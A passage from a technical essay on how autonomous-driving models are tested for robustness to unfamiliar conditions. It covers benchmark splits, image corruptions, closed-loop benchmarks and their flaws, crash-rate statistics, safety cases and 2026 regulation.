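Four well-known predictors were trained separately on each split, as was a naive baseline that receives no map and no information about other road users. With an ordinary random split, the average error in predicted final position was only 0.6% higher on the test scenes than on the validation scenes. It was 21% higher with BackgroundAgents, 13% with Environments and 11% with EgoSafeShift.

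Ranking the splits by position error alone would be misleading, because their order changes when they are ranked by predicted collisions. EgoSafeShift had the smallest rise in position error, but its rate of predicted collisions rose by 26%, while that rate fell by 22% with BackgroundAgents and 5% with Environments.

Navarro and colleagues combine the results into two scores. For each kind of error, they calculate

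√[(reference error / model error on familiar scenes) × (reference error / model error on held-out scenes)]

and average the results over five kinds of error. For "quality", the reference is the naive baseline. For "stability", it is the same model trained and tested on the random split. Higher is better for both. The table gives the averages over the three splits.

| Predictor | Quality | Stability |
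|---|---|---|
| Wayformer | 2.80 | 0.95 |
| AutoBot | 2.28 | 0.84 |
| MTR | 2.24 | 0.99 |
| SceneTransformer | 1.76 | 0.97 |
| Naive baseline | 1.00 | 1.03 |

The rankings are nearly opposite, with eight of the ten pairs of models in reverse order. The baseline is the most stable because it had little accuracy to lose. AutoBot is the least stable, and its collision rate rose by 45% on the held-out EgoSafeShift scenes, more than any other model's. But the rate after the shift matters more for safety than the size of the rise, and AutoBot's was still the lowest at 3.2%, less than half of Wayformer's 6.6%.

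Stability also depends on how hard each split is. Wayformer's final position error on EgoSafeShift rose from 2.11 metres on familiar scenes to 2.36 on held-out ones, but its stability for that error is about 1.04, which looks like an improvement. Removing the risky scenes from training and validation made the familiar part easier, which raised the stability score. The roads that Environments holds out are mostly long, straight corridors with few crossings, so that split tests a move to simpler roads.

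### VLA models with damaged images

GWMDriveVLA tests ten families of VLA models, and one driving model of another kind, with the same software. In the main robustness test, Fu and colleagues scored each model on 12,146 NAVSIM scenes, using clean images and nine altered versions. The five primary corruptions are blur, halved brightness, motion blur, heavy JPEG compression and random noise. The other four are fog, rain, snow and overexposure. The table gives NAVSIM scores out of 100 for six of the models, five of which were trained partly with reinforcement learning. DriveBase+ is the paper's own model.

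| Model | Clean | Mean of five primary corruptions | Fog | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DriveBase+ | 91.3 | 90.8 | 89.3 | 86.0 |
| ReCogDrive-8B | 90.9 | 89.9 | 88.7 | 85.1 |
| Qwen-Drive | 90.5 | 88.6 | 89.0 | 88.7 |
| WAM-Flow | 90.4 | 88.5 | 82.6 | 78.3 |
| AutoVLA | 89.5 | 83.9 | 59.2 | 56.9 |
| OneVL | 88.9 | 88.0 | 86.2 | 86.1 |

Fu and colleagues ranked 11 models on clean images and on images with snow, noise or overexposure. Snow changed the ranking most, reversing the order of 17 of the 55 pairs of models. The rank correlation between clean images and snow was (38 − 17) / 55, or 0.38, where 1 would mean an identical order. AutoVLA fell from sixth to last, while OneVL rose from seventh to second. Noise and overexposure reversed only four pairs each.

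DriveBase+ was trained on clean, blurred and darkened images. In a smaller model, this training reduced the average performance drop from blurring and darkening from 2.20 points to 0.38, without reducing performance on clean images. Among corruptions absent from training, almost all of the benefit was for motion blur, which resembles the blur used in training. This explains why DriveBase+ leads under all five primary corruptions but not in snow.

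A small drop in score under corruption can also mean that a model makes little use of its cameras. One version of the NoRD model lost only 0.3 points on average under the three primary corruptions that DriveBase+ had not trained on, but its score without corruption was just 76.6. Replacing every image with plain grey lowered its score by 18.6 points and AutoVLA's by more than 43. Researchers should therefore report a grey-image test alongside any claim of robustness.

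Small differences at the top of the table mean little unless all models are scored in the same way. Some papers let a model produce several paths and report the one that scores best against the true outcome, which is not available while driving. Choosing the best of six paths raised scores by 0.90 to 1.34 points for several models, more than the 0.83 points that separate the five best earlier methods. The gains are this large partly because NAVSIM gives zero to a path that causes a collision or leaves the drivable area. In one scene, two paths never more than 46 centimetres apart scored about 87 and zero.

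### Equal averages, unequal worst cases

Suppose two systems complete the following percentages of test trips.

| System | Clear day | Night | Rain | Snow | Roadworks | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95 | 90 | 88 | 86 | 81 | 88 |
| B | 99 | 98 | 97 | 96 | 50 | 88 |

Systems A and B both complete an average of 88% of trips across the five conditions, but B fails half its trips through roadworks. Weighting each condition by how often it occurs makes B look better than A. If 70% of trips are on clear days, 15% at night, 10% in rain, 4% in snow and 1% through roadworks, B completes 98% of all trips and A completes 93%.

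The better choice depends on whether B can recognise roadworks before it enters them. If it can, the developer can exclude roadworks from the ODD and use B everywhere else. Otherwise, A is safer for road workers.

WAM-Flow and Qwen-Drive, for example, differ by 0.15 points on clean images and by 0.13 points on the mean of the five primary corruptions, but by 10.4 points in snow.

Worst-condition scores are noisier than averages, because the lowest of many results is usually low partly because of bad luck. If a system's true success rate is 80% in each of ten conditions, and researchers run 100 trips in each, the lowest result will typically be about 74%. Researchers should repeat the worst condition with new trips before drawing conclusions from it. A worst-condition score also covers only the conditions tested.

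### Closed-loop benchmarks

Scores on Bench2Drive have risen quickly. SteerVLA reached 90.7 out of 100 in February 2026. By November, *ROSE-Drive* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) had reached 97.7 and successfully completed 92.7% of routes. This is slightly better than PDM-Lite, a rule-based driver that receives the true position of everything from the simulator. ROSE-Drive leaves the driving model unchanged and adds software that can take over steering or speed for particular manoeuvres, such as passing an obstacle.

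Fail2Drive tests whether such scores hold when familiar situations change. Gerstenecker and colleagues built 100 pairs of routes, with the same location and traffic within each pair. One route uses a standard CARLA scenario, and the other changes one thing, such as replacing a pedestrian with an animal. The table gives the percentage of routes completed successfully by the four strongest learned models and by a rule-based driver adapted to the new scenarios.

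| Model | Bench2Drive score | Familiar routes | Changed routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanT 2.0 (true positions) | 92.4 | 85.0 | 58.0 |
| HiP-AD | 86.8 | 70.7 | 56.7 |
| SimLingo | 85.1 | 79.3 | 55.0 |
| TransFuser++ | 84.2 | 78.5 | 61.1 |
| Rule-based (true positions) | 97.0 | 97.0 | 95.3 |

Across seven learned models, success fell by an average of 22.8% of its original value. The rule-based driver's results show that nearly all the changed routes are drivable. TransFuser++ has the lowest Bench2Drive score in the table but did best of the learned models on the changed routes.

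The pairs also show what the models had learned instead of general rules. PlanT 2.0 fell from a perfect score to zero on a construction scenario when the cones were removed but the large warning sign stayed, even though it received the true positions of the remaining objects. TransFuser++ failed completely when the main sign was removed. All four models fell from near-perfect scores to zero when a wall blocked the road, usually one printed with a picture of a road. TransFuser++ drove into the wall even though it has lidar, which measures the wall's surface regardless of what is printed on it.

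A combined measure of driving score and success fell by 7.2% when the models only had to slow down for something that looked unfamiliar, and by 53.6% when they had to do something new, such as stop and wait at a fully blocked road.

By November 2026, ROSE-Drive had scored 90.3 on Fail2Drive, averaged over familiar and changed routes, using a driving model that scores 86.8 alone. It does much worse on Longest6, a set of 36 longer routes, where it scored 52 with the model that reached 97.7 on Bench2Drive.

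Closed-loop scores also have faults. In *Comfortably Stuck*, Aghajanzadeh, Schwarzfischer and colleagues (2026) found that Bench2Drive's default controller often steers towards the next point on the route instead of using the model's steering. In some scenarios, it did so in more than half of all frames. When they turned this off on ten routes, one model, UniAD, fell from 53.4 to 19.8 and completed no route successfully. Another model, VAD, was unaffected. A baseline that follows the route at 5 metres per second without using sensor data scored 48.6, close to both models' original scores.

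The benchmark's comfort score was also faulty. It counts one-second periods without harsh movement, so a car that gets stuck still scores well. Across eight models, the score's correlation with time spent standing still was 0.97. When comfort was measured per metre, the correlation fell to 0.06.

### From the simulator to the road

Even a perfect benchmark score may not carry over to a real car, because simulated images, road users and vehicles differ from real ones. Gerstenecker and colleagues accept that robustness in CARLA is not sufficient for robustness on the road, but argue that it is necessary. They add that a paired test doesn't need perfect realism because it measures the effect of one change.

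The reply works well for models trained in CARLA. If such a model drives into a blocked road there, it has learned a poor rule, and more realistic graphics would not fix that. The reply works less well for models trained on real images, which may fail in CARLA only because its graphics differ from their training data. Nguyen and colleagues had this concern when they tested Alpamayo 1.5 in simulation. Simulators built from real recordings, such as VISTA, produce more realistic images but do not make other road users react more realistically.

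Timing is another part of the gap, since many simulators pause until the model finishes. SteerVLA takes 2.51 seconds to produce a command, yet its simulated car received commands 20 times a second. *Triage Before Fine-Tuning* (2026) tested candidate models on a real vehicle with a deadline of 1.2 seconds per plan. DriveVA, which had the highest benchmark score, met the deadline when only its computation was timed. When the timing also included receiving images and sending out the plan, it typically took 1.50 seconds and missed the deadline every time.

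*DrivingBench* (2026) tested general-purpose AI models by having them drive a real Toyota Corolla, which kept moving while they generated their next commands. The median time before a new driving command ranged from 4.9 seconds for OpenAI's Astra to 22.2 seconds for Anthropic's Fable. In Astra's runs, the car typically travelled about 4 metres between the last image the model received and the start of the command based on it.

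Physical tests can also confirm simulation results. *Real-World Perturbation Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) compared a driving model with a fine-tuned version. Both completed all three runs in normal conditions. In 12 runs with wet ground, mud, sun or raindrops, the original model failed 11 times and the fine-tuned one never failed. The failures were collisions, oversteering or leaving the road. As in simulation, the normal runs did not reveal the difference between the models. But 12 runs are too few to estimate how often the fine-tuned model would fail, and physical tests of dangerous situations are expensive and risky.

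### Tests that become targets

Once researchers publish a test condition, developers can train for it. DriveBase+, for example, was openly trained on blur and darkness, and Fu and colleagues reported its results on those conditions separately from its results on corruptions it had not been trained on.

ROSE-Drive shows how much practising on a test can raise the score. It uses AI coding agents to study failed runs and revise the software added to a driving model, first on Bench2Drive and then on Fail2Drive. On Fail2Drive, the driving model AutoMoT scored 74.8 by itself, 81.3 with added software that had not yet been revised on that test, and 87.4 after the revision. About half of the gain therefore came before the system had practised on the test. Fail2Drive's rules forbid training on its scenarios. ROSE-Drive's revisions did not change the driving models' weights, but they used the test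 routes to improve the system, so 81.3 is the better estimate of how it handles new conditions.

Huang and colleagues also kept Longest6 out of development. On this benchmark, AutoMoT scored 25 by itself and 36, 44 and 52 with successive versions of the software, so the improvements were not just memorised answers to Bench2Drive and Fail2Drive. But a developer who saw only the score of 97.7 on Bench2Drive would badly overestimate the system.

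Test designers can freeze a system before they reveal new routes, as Bench2Drive's second set of 220 routes made possible. They can also keep some routes secret. ControlledShifts makes it easy to create new splits, but it draws them from public recordings that developers may already have trained on.

### Models pretrained on web data

If a model was trained only on a known set of drives, researchers can check whether the data includes snow. A vision-language model, however, may have learned from billions of web images, including snowy roads, overturned lorries and perhaps the test images themselves. Gerstenecker and colleagues consider it impractical to trace all of that training data. They allow general pretraining, forbid training on their own scenarios, and include situations unlikely to appear in real driving data.

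This rule is reasonable if the aim is to predict how a car will drive. If a model learned to recognise a horse on the road from web images, that ability will help it drive, so the test should count it. The rule does not help if the model's training data included the test itself. Newly recorded or built scenes are the best protection against that, and DrivingBench's live drives have the same advantage.

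A model may be unable to drive around something even if it has seen it in web data. In Mallak and Maalouf's tests, using features from pretrained models raised the success rate in shifted conditions from 57.2% to between 84.0% and 88.5%. On Fail2Drive, SimLingo, which is built on a pretrained vision-language model, succeeded 30.6% less often on changed routes, compared with 22.2% less often for TransFuser++, which is not. The tests use different simulators, and they also change different things. Most of the changes in Mallak and Maalouf's tests affect how the road looks, while many of Fail2Drive's require a manoeuvre that the model never practised. When pedestrians walked along its lane, SimLingo often described a car or cyclist that was not there, and it collided in 87% of runs.

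Researchers can define "unfamiliar" more precisely by stating what it is relative to. A scene may be absent from the driving data but common on the web, or it may look familiar but require a new action. Reporting these cases separately would show whether a model needs better perception or more examples of what to do.

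## What can evidence show about conditions nobody has listed?

A robustness test covers only the conditions that somebody chose to test. Driving on public roads can also expose a system to conditions nobody listed, so miles driven are the main evidence about them. How much those miles can show depends on how rare the harm is and how long the software and its surroundings stay the same.

### What a clean record establishes

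Suppose an event has the same small probability r in every mile, and the miles are independent. The chance of no event in n miles is (1 − r)ⁿ, or about e^(−rn). It falls to 5% when rn equals ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. If r were above 3/n, a clean record would take more than one-in-twenty luck, so statisticians use

r ≤ 3/n

as the 95% upper bound. After a million miles without an event, the rate could still plausibly be as high as 3 per million.

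Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to road deaths in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. Americans died at a rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles driven, so a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show that its rate was no higher. 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's self-driving fleet, the forerunner of Waymo, had covered about 1.3 million miles by then.

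Waymo reached 271.3 million driverless miles at the end of June 2026 and, at 4 million miles a week, would have passed RAND's figure within days. But the formula requires a record with no deaths. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) counts two deaths in crashes reported to NHTSA by all companies since 2021, but doesn't identify the companies or who was at fault. The table shows how much even one death would matter for a fleet with Waymo's mileage.

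| Deaths in 271.3 million miles | 95% upper bound per 100 million miles | Miles needed to get the bound down to 1.09 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.10 | 275 million |
| 1 | 1.75 | 435 million |
| 2 | 2.32 | 578 million |

The national death rate is also a rough benchmark. It includes motorcyclists, who die about 20 times as often per mile, and this makes the target too easy. The way crashes are counted has the opposite effect, because a crash between two human drivers counts once against the miles of both cars, while a robotaxi's crash counts in full against the robotaxi's miles alone. Waymo uses local benchmarks that correct for this difference, but still considers its mileage too low for a statistically significant result on deaths.

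Measuring a death rate takes far more driving than showing that it is below a given limit. Kalra and Paddock calculate that a fleet would have to drive 8.8 billion miles, with about 96 deaths, to estimate a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20%. At 4 million miles a week, that would take 42 years.

The record is much stronger for more common harms. On Waymo's benchmark, human drivers would have had about 58 crashes with serious injury or worse over the same distance, and Waymo's cars had three. Even the 95% upper bound for a count of three, about eight crashes, is 13% of the human figure. The evidence is weaker for individual cities. Waymo lists a 100% reduction in serious crashes for Atlanta, where its cars have driven 8.6 million miles. Human drivers would have had about 1.9 such crashes over that distance, so a fleet that drove no better than they do would have a 15%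 chance of having no serious crashes.

### New software and new places

All of this assumes that r stays the same, and a software update can change it. If a release stays in service for six weeks, the fleet drives about 24 million miles with it. If there are no deaths in that time, the upper bound from those miles alone is 12.5 deaths per 100 million miles, more than eleven times the human rate.

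Waymo pools the miles from all its releases. It argues that splitting them would reduce statistical power, and that safety researchers routinely group different versions of a technology, such as automatic emergency braking from several manufacturers. The pooled miles show whether the service has reduced crashes so far, but they are weaker evidence about next month's release. Most of the software carries over, so the old miles should get some weight, though the school-bus fault of August 2025 shows why full weight would be too generous. The crash record can't be used to determine the right weight. If each earlier mile counts as half a mile, the bound in this example is about 2.0 per 100 million.

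A new city raises the same problem. By Waymo's benchmarks, human drivers have serious crashes about four times as often per mile in San Francisco as in Phoenix. A safety record from one city therefore can't simply be applied to another, even when the driver hasn't changed. For some conditions, the record includes almost no miles. Waymo notes that its current cities get no appreciable snow, and its crash comparison covers only surface streets. The 95% reduction is therefore not evidence about snow or about the freeways that California closed to Waymo's cars.

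### Estimating what a fleet has not yet met

Crash counts don't show how much of the road's variety a fleet has already encountered. The statistician I. J. Good published a simple way to estimate this in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If a developer sorts N recorded situations into types, and N₁ of the types occur exactly once, then

chance that the next situation is of an unseen type ≈ N₁ / N

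If 200 of 10,000 recordings are each the only one of their type, the chance that the next recording will be of a new type is about 2%. If we remove one recording at random, there is a 2% chance that its type is missing from the other 9,999, because this happens only for those 200 recordings. The next recording should be new about as often, provided it comes from the same source.

The estimate's main weakness is that it holds only while conditions stay the same, so it fails in a new city or in the car's first winter. An update can also change the conditions a car encounters, because other drivers react to how it drives.

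The recordings must also be independent, so developers should count 20 clips of a single street parade as one encounter. Counting the clips separately makes parades look common although the fleet has met only one, and the estimate comes out too low.

The estimate also depends on how finely developers sort conditions into types. A developer who files closed ramps and coned-off lanes together under "construction zone" has fewer types that occur only once than one who separates them, and so gets a lower estimate even though the cars are no safer.

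An unseen type may also be harmless. One way to estimate the danger is to check how the cars handled their first encounter with each type now on the list. If they handled one in 40 of these first encounters badly, the chance that the next situation is both new and badly handled is 2% × 1/40, or one in 2,000. This estimate is probably too low, because the types still missing after 10,000 recordings are likely to be rarer and stranger than those found early.

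### Known and unknown hazards

ISO 21448, an international standard published in 2022, covers the "safety of the intended functionality", which concerns harm from a vehicle in which nothing has broken. For example, a camera may work as designed, but the network that interprets its images may mistake a stop sign printed on the side of a van for a real one. The standard sorts scenarios by whether the developer knows about them and whether they are hazardous. The table gives the usual response to each category.

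| | Not hazardous | Hazardous |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Check that it stays so | Redesign, restrict the ODD, test again |
| Unknown | None until someone finds it | Search on the road, in simulation and in field data |

The aim is to shrink both hazardous groups until the remaining risk is acceptable. A closed ramp with an unusual sign might start as an unknown hazard, become a known one after the first car drives past it, and then a known safe scenario once a fix has passed its tests. Scenarios can also move back. Waymo's cars mostly handled stopped school buses, a known scenario, until an update made that scenario hazardous again.

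Nobody can count unknown hazards directly, but the Good-Turing estimate and the record of first encounters together give a rough idea of how often a fleet will meet one and whether that rate is falling. This is more useful than counting tested scenarios, because testers can add scenarios for years without covering the ones that matter.

### Joining the evidence in a safety case

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) defines a safety case as a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for the market. The argument starts with a broad claim and divides it until each part is small enough to support with evidence.

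The claim that a robotaxi is acceptably safe around freeway construction might be split into four parts. The first is that the car recognises closures, which could be supported by tests on recordings not used in its training. The second is that it stays out of closures it has recognised, which needs closed-loop simulation and track tests. The third is that unfamiliar kinds of closure are rare, which the developer could support with a Good-Turing estimate from fleet recordings. The fourth is that the company will notice quickly if any of the other three is wrong. Splitting the claim this way shows where evidence is missing. A developer with excellent recognition tests but no evidence about the planner would have no support for the second part, which is the part that failed in the flooded-road case.

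UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, covers safety cases for vehicles without a human driver. It lists the subjects that the safety argument has to address, including operation and maintenance, but sets no pass mark for driving performance. The developer must attach measurements to its claims and keep taking them while the vehicles are in service. Suppose a company claims that its cars enter no more than one in 10,000 of the closures they pass. If they enter three of the next 5,000, the claim is doubtful even if nobody was hurt, because a fleet that met it would have only about a 1.4% chance of entering three or more.

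ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, adds requirements for machine learning. It is a "publicly available specification", which ISO issues more quickly than a full standard and expects to revise. Developers have to specify what their training and test data must cover, record the known gaps, and argue that the trained model meets its safety requirements. The developer in the first section, whose ODD includes light snow but whose data show it in two of every thousand hours, would have to explain why that is enough or find other evidence.

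Safety cases are open to the objection that the developer writes the argument and chooses the evidence. Waymo keeps a safety case and evaluates each candidate release against acceptance criteria, but its cars still entered closed freeway lanes after the June 2026 fix. An outside reviewer can help, mostly by finding weak steps in the argument, but is no more able than the developer to list conditions that nobody has thought of.

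### What the law requires

Regulators have largely adopted the safety case, but many of the rules are new or not yet in effect.

| Rules | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| UN rules on automated driving | UN vote in June 2026; entry into force expected in January 2027 |
| UN Regulation No. 156 on software updates | In force since 2021 |
| EU approval rules for automated driving | In force since 2022, with later amendments |
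| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since 2024; government plans the full approval regime for the second half of 2027 |
| China | Software-update standard in force for new vehicle types since January 2026; national automated driving rule based on the UN draft |
| US federal | Crash reporting and recalls, with no approval before deployment |
| California | New rules since 28 April 2026, some of them phased in |

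The UN adopted the same text under two treaties, as Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. According to CTV News' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*, countries in the older treaty will accept each other's approvals. The United States, Canada and China voted under the other treaty, which has no mutual recognition. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that a country in that group can adopt all or part of the text, or give written notice that it cannot.

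The text requires an audited safety management system, a safety case, and monitoring after deployment. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for a new UN Global Technical Regulation* (2026), manufacturers must also validate the system in simulation, on a track and on real roads. Sidley notes that the draft sets no single performance threshold.

California has the most specific rules on the limits of a vehicle's operational design domain (ODD). The California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires a manufacturer to certify that its vehicles cannot drive themselves outside their stated ODD. The manufacturer must list common conditions that the vehicles can't handle reliably, such as fog, black ice or construction zones, and describe how they react to them. It must also explain how the system identifies weather bad enough to require a stop. The EU's original 2022 text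 requires a system to detect when a condition of its ODD no longer holds and to anticipate leaving the ODD. In Britain, an authorisation must specify the locations and circumstances in which a vehicle may drive itself. US federal law has no equivalent.

California requires manufacturers to describe their detection method but sets no minimum detection rate. A manufacturer could meet the requirement with a monitor that misses half of all construction zones, unless the department's reviewers objected to the safety case. The duty to recognise listed conditions also doesn't cover unlisted ones.

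**Events in service.** The federal government requires companies to report crashes. In 2026 NHTSA asked to renew a lighter version of that requirement for three years. California now also collects reports of system failures and of cars that get stuck in a travel lane until a person drives or retrieves them. For each stuck car, the company must state whether the car blocked an emergency vehicle and whether other cars from the same fleet were stuck at the same time. After the San Francisco power outage, that information came out through hearings and the press.

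The new reports replace counts of "disengagements", the occasions when a test driver took over or the technology switched itself off. Companies must still report hard braking during testing, but not once they have a deployment permit. If a robotaxi drives into a closed lane and out again without crashing, the incident fits none of the routine reporting categories. A police officer who sees it can issue a notice of noncompliance, which the company must pass to the department within 72 hours, or 24 if the officer marks it as urgent.

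UN Regulation No. 156 requires a manufacturer to have an approved process for managing updates, track software versions, and check whether a change affects the vehicle's approval. China's standard is similar. California requires approval before a company adds a road type or a new area, raises the top speed by more than 15 mph, or removes a listed restriction. It does not list ordinary model retraining as a change that needs approval. The August 2025 release that led to the school-bus recall changed how the cars predicted the behavior of other road users, so on its own it would not have needed prior approval under these rules.

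California also requires test miles, but they are weak evidence of safety. For most vehicles, the minimum is 50,000 miles at each stage of testing. A system that caused injury crashes ten times as often as human drivers in Waymo's cities would average about 1.9 such crashes in 50,000 miles, and would have a 15% chance of causing none. Meeting the minimum therefore can't show that a car is as safe as a human driver, though the requirement may keep out companies that have barely tested their cars.

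The department's new enforcement powers may matter more. Under the 2018 rules, it could only suspend or revoke a permit. It can now reduce the size of a fleet or restrict it to certain hours, weather or roads, as the department did with Waymo's freeway driving in November 2026.

### Should regulators measure uncertainty or results?

Some of these rules could go further and require a developer to prove that its cars recognise unfamiliar conditions. The best argument for this is that a regulator could test it within weeks, without waiting for someone to be hurt. The regulator could stage 300 different scenes that the developer has not seen, with odd closures, flooded dips and broken signals. If the car responded safely to every one, the 3/n rule would give an upper limit of 1% on the failure rate for scenes of that kind. The test would also need a limit on false alarms, because otherwise a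 car could pass by stopping for everything.

The case for judging results alone is that people care about crashes, not how a car avoids them. A rule about uncertainty could tie developers to methods that work poorly. A well-calibrated uncertainty score can still be useless to a planner, and the Waymo car that entered the flood had already detected the danger. Delay can also cause harm. Waymo cites RAND modelling in which deploying cars early, when they were only slightly safer than human drivers, prevented more harm than waiting for much better ones.

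Deaths, though, are too rare to judge a single software release by, and every car in a fleet can repeat a mistake before the statistics show it. Regulators also depend on companies to report crashes honestly. In October 2023, another driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a car from Cruise, then a rival of Waymo. The Cruise car hit the pedestrian, stopped, then dragged the person 20 feet. California revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had shown regulators the video but paused it before the dragging.

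Much of the disagreement goes away if "results" include what a car does at its limits as well as crashes. One such result is how often a fleet enters the closures it encounters, which a regulator can use without trusting a confidence score or preferring one design. These entries are also common enough to measure within a single release. The rate would not cover a hazard that nobody has named, so staged tests with secret scenes would still be useful. But California's routine reports include miles driven and not closures encountered, so the department can't calculate even this rate from them.
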